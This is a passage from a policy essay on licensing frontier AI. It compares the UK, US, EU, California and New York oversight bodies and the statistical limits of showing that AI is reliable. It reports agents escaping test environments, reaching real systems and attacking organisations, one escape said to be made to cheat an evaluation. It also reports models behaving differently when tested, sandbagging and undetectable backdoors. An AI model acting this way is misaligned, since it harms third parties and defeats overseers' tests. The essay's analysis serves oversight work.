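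Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the most dangerous uses. Montgomery thought existing agencies could do much of this and worried that creating a new one would slow things down. In the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, Thierer and two colleagues similarly argue that civil rights law, consumer protection, product recalls and the courts already apply to AI, and that governments can create new tools "as actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise". They were opposing the six-month pause, but their argument applies just as well to a licensing agency.

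Senator Christopher Coons replied to Montgomery that existing agencies were short of money and lacked many of the legal powers they needed. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that anyone could regulate AI by its use when the same model could write a joke or help with election fraud.

Existing law deals reasonably well with many ordinary harms. If an employer uses a biased hiring tool, the victim can complain, a company can be held responsible, and discrimination is already illegal. But existing law is poorly suited to dangers that arise during training, before there is any use to regulate. For example, a model could be stolen, or copy itself out of the laboratory, before it had any customers.

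Thierer and colleagues also warn about lost benefits. At the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, they heard how AI could help detect strokes and cancers early. This warning is a stronger argument against a broad halt than against licensing, which would not cover most medical AI if the threshold were sensible.

### Companies that leave and models that escape

A company that dislikes the rules might move abroad. Anderljung and colleagues suggest applying the rules to any model that people in the country can use, wherever the company is based. Few developers would want to lose American customers, so this approach should work fairly well for models released to the public. It would not stop a company from training a model abroad without a licence and using it there.

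Drug regulation gives some reason for optimism, because Carpenter and Ezell report that European countries once had looser rules than the United States but moved towards the American standard rather than the reverse. They still think shared minimum rules matter more for AI than for drugs, since the harm from a badly regulated model could spread across borders. A national pause would give companies even more reason to leave than a regulator would, because no amount of safety evidence would let them continue at home.

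Open models are harder to regulate because an agency can order a company to withdraw a model but has no practical way to collect every copy. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights online. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though their model did not match it.

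Somebody could also take an open model trained with slightly less computing power than the licensing limit and train it further. To prevent this, Anderljung and colleagues suggest minimum rules for publishing models trained with as little as a tenth or a hundredth of that limit.

Russell thought that policing the spread of software was essentially impossible and proposed controlling the hardware instead. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so governments might require chips that run only software with an authorised signature or, better, a proof of safety that the chip can check. Russell admitted that this would be a huge task for governments, manufacturers and users. It would also need a usable definition of safety, which Russell said did not yet exist. A pause could not recall leaked copies, but it would prevent companies from making the next model that might leak.

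### The danger of false comfort

Supporters of a pause object instead that a weak agency could be worse than none. If the public thinks someone has checked the models, the pressure for stronger action may disappear. Anderljung and colleagues see a similar risk in hurried audits, which can make a model look safer than it is. The objection is strongest against an agency that reviews models just before release, because by then the company has already trained them.

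Larsen took the danger as seriously as many supporters of a pause but wanted to build the agency first. Larsen expected a short pause to do little more than delay the dangerous systems, whereas an agency could watch for the danger and then impose a longer halt. That answers the objection only if the agency has the power to stop training and is willing to use it.

A weak agency can gain powers later, as the FDA did in 1938, but only after a mass poisoning. Until an AI agency can refuse to approve a model, it would be safer to publish its test results without issuing anything that looks like a certificate of approval.

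## The bodies that governments built from 2023 to 2025

No government set up the kind of licensing agency that Altman, Larsen and the two senators proposed in 2023. Britain and the United States created institutes that test models when developers let them. The European Union gave a new office legal power over developers, and California and New York passed laws that rely mainly on publicity and fines.

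### Britain's institute

The British institute began as a taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. That November, around the time of its AI summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justified this partly by the danger that people would use AI to undermine trust in society or threaten international security.

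The institute began testing models that same month. By December 2025 it had evaluated more than 30, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The tests covered hacking, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people. The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Its funding has been about £66 million a year. An undated page on its website mentions over 30 technical staff, a figure that is probably out of date.

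In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks and not work on bias or free speech.

eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in July 2026 the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs over four days. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went outside the limits of cyber tests and reached real systems. The institute found no resulting harm.

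But the institute cannot make a company do anything. In January 2026 an MP asked what the government could do to delay or ban a model that the institute thought likely to help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that AI should be regulated "at the point of use", with powers from the laws for each sector (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This is an odd answer for a general-purpose model, which has no single sector. In another reply the same day, also on Parallel Parliament, Narayan declined to give a "running commentary" on which companies had let the institute test their models before release.

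The government had earlier promised to put the institute on a statutory footing and to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In November 2026 Britain still had no such law. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute's work but says it "is not a regulator". The ten gaps it lists include the lack of a legal right to examine models, a duty on companies to report incidents, and a power to halt releases.

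Others want a separate body to fill those gaps. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, has proposed a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Parliament's human rights committee also wants a new oversight body, Woollacott reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). A separate regulator would let the AI Security Institute keep its good relations with developers, which it needs while access is voluntary. Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) describes it as already "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

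### The American institute and its change of purpose

The US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and standards but does not regulate companies. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models. According to NIST, it also tested a model jointly with the British institute before the model's release.

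Biden's order also used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the reporting requirement without a vote in Congress.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it the industry's main point of contact in government and told it to assess foreign AI systems and guard against burdensome regulation by other countries. CAISI later evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Officials also renegotiated the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports.

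The policy shifted again less than a year later, in May 2026, when CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) says that some of this testing would take place in classified environments. The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering advance clearance for new models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

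One administration moved the institute away from safety and then partly back towards it, without asking Congress either time. This did less damage than it might have, because the testing continued and more companies joined. But a body without a statute depends on what the current administration wants from it. The department that CAISI belongs to ordered the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026, which CAISI could not have done itself.

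### The EU AI Office

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026.

The European Commission set up the AI Office within its own organization by a decision of 24 January 2024, before the AI Act that the office would run became law. Bonini (2024), in *The Office for Artificial Intelligence of the European Union is born*, reported that the office would start work that June and have 140 staff. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) dates its official opening to August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began. Counting from either date, the office had about a year or more to learn the subject before it could punish anyone.

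By 2026 the European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

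The office's powers are much stronger than those of the two institutes. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers "among the most far-reaching" that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

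In July 2026 the Commission adopted detailed rules for its evaluations, including how it would access models through the interfaces that other software uses, according to the law firm Sorainen. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most capable models were also asked about their extra duties.

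By then the office had an obvious case to investigate. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Stan reports that they did this to cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic's Claude had also reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for the developers to get their models under control, and that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that this was the first time Brussels had publicly raised a recall in connection with actual incidents.

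In October the Commission asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not fined a developer or recalled a model under these powers.

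The case may also expose a gap in the law, because the AI Act exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose report Stanciuc summarises, that the escapes could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Legal experts doubt that the Act covers them, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question. If the experts are right, Europe's regulator has little power over the testing stage, when these dangers appeared.

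The office also relies heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter whose supporters, including Stuart Russell, complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

The Act is a statute, but it is still subject to politics. A package of amendments delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, until August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models did not change. The delay required new legislation, whereas one signature ended the reporting duty in Washington.

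### California and New York

In February 2024 the California senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which came closer than any other American bill to the licensing proposals of 2023. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year.

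An earlier version of the bill would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee all this. Legislators removed the agency in August 2024, before passing the bill, but kept the state Attorney General's power to ask a court to stop dangerous work.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and so could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. Supporters of a pause make a similar complaint about weak agencies, but here it helped to defeat a bill stronger than the law that replaced it.

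Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The law drew on the expert report on frontier AI that Newsom had commissioned after the veto. Since 1 January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and follow what they publish. They must report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The law protects whistleblowers, and the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. It does not require outside audits or ban the release of a dangerous model.

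New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

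### Their powers compared

| Body or law | Obtain a model | Test it before release | Fine a developer | Stop a release | Stop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | No | No | No |
| CAISI (US) | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | No | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Doubtful, because of the research exemption | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but developers need no prior approval | No express power |
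| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No | No, but developers had to test | Through the courts | Through the courts | Through the courts |
| SB 53 (California) | No | No | Through the courts, up to $1 million a violation | No | No |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | No | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No | No |

Only the AI Office is a full regulator, with staff who can investigate a developer and then act against it. New York's office will be a limited regulator. California has binding rules but no specialised agency to enforce them, and the British and American institutes only test and advise.

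None of this amounts to approval regulation. Even the AI Office has to find a problem before it can hold a model back.

### How long they took

| Body or law | First announced or introduced | Began to work | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | April 2023 | First tests, November 2023 | 7 months |
| US institute | November 2023 | First testing agreements, August 2024 | 10 months |
| SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
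| RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |

The EU took 5.25 years, so one year of warning, as in the earlier example, would leave a gap of 4.25 years. A six-month pause would cover less than an eighth of that gap.

Much of the EU's delay was deliberate. The proposal took 39 months to become law, and the law set enforcement for 24 months after that. Developers and officials needed some of those 24 months to prepare. Still, if capability doubled every 3.6 months, as in the earlier example, it would grow about a hundredfold in that time. Real growth was probably slower for at least part of the period, but shortening the grace period would be a sensible way to save time.

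The 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. EU governments added some to their version in December 2022, and the European Parliament wrote its own in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made the subject urgent. The powers took three years and eight months, counting from December 2022. Legislators could add them that quickly because they already had a bill to amend.

The Commission happened to make its proposal 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. If it had waited until then and taken just as long, its powers would have arrived in early 2028. Even with the head start, they arrived a few days too late for OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, though the research exemption might have left the office little power to respond anyway.

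### What governments gained by starting early

Governments gained capacity in these years. A British team has tested dozens of models and can detect when an agent goes beyond its limits. The AI Office could send developers detailed questions three weeks after its powers began because its staff had already worked on the subject for two years.

A pause in 2023 would not have produced all of this, because GPT-4 was too weak for researchers to learn much from it about agents that break out of test environments. But governments could still have hired testers during a pause, and a long enough pause would have delayed such agents, which are among the dangers the institutes now know how to detect.

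The record fits a less flattering account just as well: governments built what was easy and left out the power to keep models off the market. The two institutes without legal powers each took less than a year, while the one body that can recall a model took more than five years. California dropped its proposed agency and later its limits on release, and New York dropped its ban before the governor signed the bill.

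Governments may have avoided licensing because nobody knew how to test whether a model was safe enough, which would have made a power to refuse arbitrary. But a right to examine models and a duty to report incidents need no agreed definition of safety, and SB 53 shows that a legislature can impose a reporting duty within a year. The more likely reason Britain has neither is that ministers preferred voluntary cooperation and did not want to upset the companies that provided it.

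Britain and the United States learned first and put off taking powers, which is nearly the reverse of a government taking its powers early and filling in the rules as it learns. They still have to grant those powers, which is the slow part. If British ministers introduced a bill in January 2027 and moved as fast as California did with SB 53, the law would take effect in January 2028. At the EU's pace, the new regulator could first use its powers in April 2032.

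## Whether the reliability of general-purpose AI can be shown

People fly in aircraft, live near chemical plants and take drugs that can have fatal side effects. They accept these dangers partly because experts know roughly how often things go wrong, and a regulator has decided that such failures are rare enough. If developers could give the same assurance about AI by showing that their systems seldom fail, governments could let most of the work continue and stop only the systems that did not meet the standard.

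That bargain works only if a developer can find out how often its system fails. Developers can usually do this for ordinary mistakes but probably not for rare disasters, for reasons that engineers understood long before ChatGPT.

### Reliability, safety and alignment

A system is reliable if it does its task, safe if it does no serious harm, and aligned if it pursues the aims that people intended. A chatbot that gets half its sums wrong is unreliable but mostly harmless. A program that writes a convincing fraudulent email every time is reliable, and its reliability makes it dangerous. An AI agent told to reduce a hospital's complaints might reliably do so by deleting them, which is not what the people instructing it intended.

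*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent can behave consistently and judge accurately how confident it should be "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent". A regulator that certified only reliability could therefore approve a system that consistently caused harm.

Testers can use the same statistics for safety by counting harmful outcomes instead of failed tasks, provided they can define a harmful outcome and recognise one when it happens. Alignment is harder to measure this way, because a system can behave well in every test for the wrong reasons.

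### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a developer runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* per trial, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set that chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is very close to

*p* = 3/*n*.

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, the developer would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

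| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need 4.7 million trials to rule out a rate above one in a million. If the developer fixes the fault instead, it has a new system and strictly should restart the count of trials.

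Even a failure rate of one in a million tasks may not be low enough. At that rate, a service that handled 100 million tasks a day would fail 100 times a day. That would be excellent for restaurant recommendations but terrible if each failure killed someone.

### Two warnings about software from 1993

Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation's target is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Confirming this by the 3/*n* rule would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

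In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for a way around this. Their example was a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for over a million years before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for a first failure to 114 years.

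They also considered fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after programmers removed the first bug and on under 0.08 per cent after they removed the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed. Finding the 23rd would take, by coincidence, about another 340,000 years.

The most promising idea was to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, at least two of them will fail together in about

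3 × (10^−6)^2 = 3 × 10^−12

of runs, or three in a trillion. But when the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Nobody could show by testing that a particular set of versions was free of this problem, because shared failures rare enough to be acceptable are also too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either settle for a lower standard or give up trying to confirm the high one by experiment. "Neither option is very appealing," they wrote.

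Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same conclusion that year, in a paper that *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites on the limits of testing. They showed that someone who starts with no idea of a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for *T* hours without failing, should put the chance of another *t* failure-free hours at

*T* / (*T* + *t*).

A system that has run for a thousand hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another thousand without one. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels of reliability that anyone can claim scientifically as "relatively modest".

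Regulators still approve aircraft, based on evidence about their design, which includes software that must behave exactly the same way every time and backups for parts that might break. The failure rate of one in a billion is a design target, and nobody has measured it before a new type of aircraft first flies. People who argue for assurance therefore overstate how much is known about the machines people accept. The evidence for accepting them is a good record with similar machines and a design that experts can follow.

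### Why AI is harder to test

General-purpose AI is quicker to test than flight software. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing could reach their target if a system handled only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second. Few real-time systems are like that, but developers can run millions of AI conversations in parallel, so 3 million trials of a chatbot's short answers are affordable.

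Someone still has to decide whether each answer is right. If an expert spent five minutes on each, 3 million answers would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for 125 people. An AI judge would be cheaper. If it missed half of the failures at random, the developer would only need to run twice as many trials, but no number of trials would reveal a kind of failure that the judge always missed.

The 3/*n* rule also depends on assumptions that are roughly true of light bulbs and mostly false of AI.

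**The trials have to resemble real use.** Customers will find uses for a general-purpose model that its testers never thought of. Suppose these make up 1 per cent of real tasks, and the model fails at one in 100 of them. Its true failure rate is then at least one in 10,000, even if it passes all of 3 million tests.

Tests on many copies of a model are strong evidence of reliability only if the copies fail independently. Copies share the same weights, so a request that defeats one will probably defeat them all, and a thousand copies passing the same test are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Models from different companies may share faults too, since developers use similar methods and data, so it is risky to rely on one model to check another.

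**Ordinary tests can miss failures that attackers look for.** Unlike the weather an aircraft must withstand, criminals deliberately search for a model's weak points. In the 2023 Senate testimony, Russell described Go programs that played far better than any human until researchers found an unusual but legal style of play that let an average player beat them. Millions of ordinary games might not have revealed the weakness. Researchers have also shown that someone who trains a model can give it a "backdoor" that nobody else can detect, so that a particular input produces whatever output the attacker wants.

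**The system has to stay the same.** Developers replace their models every few months and customers adapt them. Evidence about the old version is still useful if the new one is similar, but nobody has a good way to measure how similar two models are in the respects that matter.

**The system has to behave the same way in a test as in use.** Models increasingly recognise tests, as described in the first section. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the clean record is almost worthless, because all *n* trials measure only how it behaves when tested. Mowshowitz (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026) complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is good at producing what an AI grader will like, whether or not the user wanted it, and warns of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). These are one blogger's impressions of a new model, but a regulator that relied on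 automated grading would have to rule out both behaviours.

### How reliable current models are

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates the difficulty of each by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

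No regulator would license a machine that failed every second time, however hard its job. At higher success rates the horizons are much shorter. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 25 minutes at 80 per cent, according to figures from METR that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes. METR's method assumes that the success rate falls along a smooth curve,

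success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *β* measures how quickly success falls off. GPT-5's two figures give a *β* of about 0.8. Extending the same curve gives a horizon of about 30 seconds at 99 per cent success and under two seconds at 99.9 per cent. If a model with a 27-hour horizon had the same *β*, it would manage about five hours at 80 per cent success and six minutes at 99 per cent.

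The curve probably doesn't hold that far out. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. But it is clear enough that models can do only shorter tasks when more reliability is required. A model that can sometimes do a day's work may still be unable to do a few minutes' work as consistently as people expect a lift to work.

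Estimates for the best models are also imprecise, because these models have completed most of METR's tasks. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the estimated time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's trend is much more certain than its individual estimates. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A regulator could use METR's chart to plan ahead, but not to decide whether to approve a particular model.

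Test results also do not carry over neatly to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation rather than from METR's tests. METR's update found that models were weak at work that is hard to check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

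#### Guessing

A dependable system should also admit when it does not know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and calculates how often, when a model fails to answer correctly, it guessed instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts this rate at 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. In October the firm had reported 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

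These rates cover only the questions a model cannot answer correctly. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If the first guesses on 59 per cent of the remaining 40, it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines to answer 16 times. If the second guesses on 4 per cent, it gives about two wrong answers. The second would be far easier to use safely, although a test that counted only correct answers would rank them equal. GPT-6.2 Astra came second in the firm's test of factual knowledge, but it still guesses on most of the questions it cannot answer.

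The spread from 4 to 59 per cent suggests that developers can reduce guessing, so a regulator could reasonably set a limit on it.

#### Agents

Rabanser and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether reliability is keeping up with ability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. One set had 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files. In the other, the models acted as customer service agents for an airline. The team used only 26 of the 50 tasks in that set because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

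Each model attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The team then reworded the instructions, changed the data format, and made the models' tools fail a fifth of the time. They also asked each model how confident it was in its work.

To score consistency, they averaged

(2*s* − 1)^2

over all the tasks, where *s* is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. A model that succeeds every time scores 1. One that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and three times out of five only 0.04. A model that always fails also scores 1, because at least its user knows what to expect.

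Over 24 months the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Models often failed tasks they had completed in an earlier attempt. They handled broken tools well but could fail after a harmless change in wording, which is the opposite of what most engineers would expect. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because more capable models have more ways to do a task.

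Newer models did improve at judging their overall chance of success, and they broke the airline's rules less often. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The study covers only two sets of tasks and used an AI judge to spot violations, and stronger models have appeared since. It is also far too small to rule out rare disasters. A model that made no serious mistake in five attempts at each of the 26 airline tasks would have 130 clean trials. Even if these were independent, the upper bound on its rate of serious mistakes would be 2.3 per cent. Because they repeat the same 26 tasks, the bound is probably closer to 11 per cent.

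Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly finds that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. If 999 failures cost $100 each and the thousandth costs $10 million, that one failure accounts for 99 per cent of the damage, and a small test will almost certainly miss it.

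### Safety cases

Since testing cannot settle the matter, developers and regulators increasingly rely on safety cases, which combine tests with other evidence. Heron, the hypothetical model from the section on licensing, can predict which changes would let a virus escape immunity from vaccines. Its developer might claim that nobody except an approved laboratory can get this help, and support the claim like this:

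| Part of the argument | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Heron refuses dangerous requests | It refused 9,900 out of 10,000 | New ways of asking |
| A separate filter blocks dangerous answers | It caught 9,990 out of 10,000 samples | Whether it misses the answers that Heron is most likely to give |
| Only approved laboratories can turn the safeguards off | Testers posed as 300 fake laboratories and all failed | The true rate could still be 1 in 100 |
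| Nobody can steal the weights | Outside experts reviewed the security | Insiders and foreign governments |

Heron answers one dangerous request in 100, and the filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. The developer multiplies these and claims that only one attempt in 100,000 will succeed.

This multiplication is the weakest step in the case, because it assumes that the safeguards fail independently. An attacker who disguises a request well enough to fool Heron may get an equally well-disguised answer, which the filter is more likely to miss. If the filter misses one in ten of those answers, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, which is a hundred times the calculated rate. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

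A regulator that noticed this could ask for tests that attack both safeguards together, but confirming the claimed rate would take 300,000 failed attempts. It would be easier for the developer to block any account after a few dangerous requests, which would hinder the attacker without improving either safeguard.

The main benefit of a safety case is that it sets out the reasoning, so a critic can find the weak step and sometimes see how to fix it. But the developer writes the case, chooses the evidence and has a strong incentive to believe the conclusion, so the regulator should probably pay someone else to write the case against it.

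### Audits

A safety case is only as good as the evidence in it, so regulators need outsiders to check that evidence. Audits can be anything from an afternoon with the developer's documents to a permanent presence in its offices, and an approval should state which kind of audit stands behind it. A simple scale might have four levels:

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor could miss |
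|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the developer's reports | Tests that the developer left out |
| 2 | Tests the finished model | Rare failures and behaviour that changes under test |
| 3 | Also sees training records and internal versions, and interviews staff | Records that the developer has falsified or withheld |
| 4 | Works inside the company continuously and checks its records against independent evidence | Dangers that nobody knows how to measure |

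Some developers have started to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's, so the upper levels have some precedent. A regulator could accept level 1 for small models and require level 4 for the most capable ones.

Industrial safety already has graded standards. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, has four "integrity levels" and requires stronger evidence at the higher ones. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at the top level, while acknowledging that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

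The auditor's independence matters as much as its access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises an American scheme in which one official sets the standard for models and decides which ones meet it. The paper suggests bringing in government-funded research centres, which take no money from developers.

A higher level of audit gives people more reason to believe the evidence but does not make the evidence stronger. Even if a perfect auditor confirms that a system completed 1,000 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be three in 1,000.

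### Proof

For some software, engineers can write down exactly what the program should do and prove mathematically that it always does so. Such a proof covers every possible input, including those that no tester would think of, so it would avoid the statistical problem.

Proving that general-purpose AI is reliable is difficult because it is hard to state precisely what to prove. "The model never helps anyone make a weapon" lacks the precision of "the program never divides by zero", because the same chemistry lesson may help a student or a murderer. Even with a precise definition, a proof would have to cover billions of weights whose individual roles nobody understands. Russell pointed out that nuclear power plants can follow a standard design that engineers know to be reasonably safe, whereas AI has no such design. Developers instead train a model and then try to correct its behaviour. Russell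 compared these corrections to reactors that "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

Proof is more promising for the ordinary software around a model. Engineers could try to prove that the program confining an agent never lets it open a network connection without permission. Such a proof would have been useful in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. It would not cover faulty hardware, an employee who granted permission by mistake, an agent that persuaded someone to help it, or the harm that an agent could do with the permissions it needs for its work.

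### A target of one in 100 million

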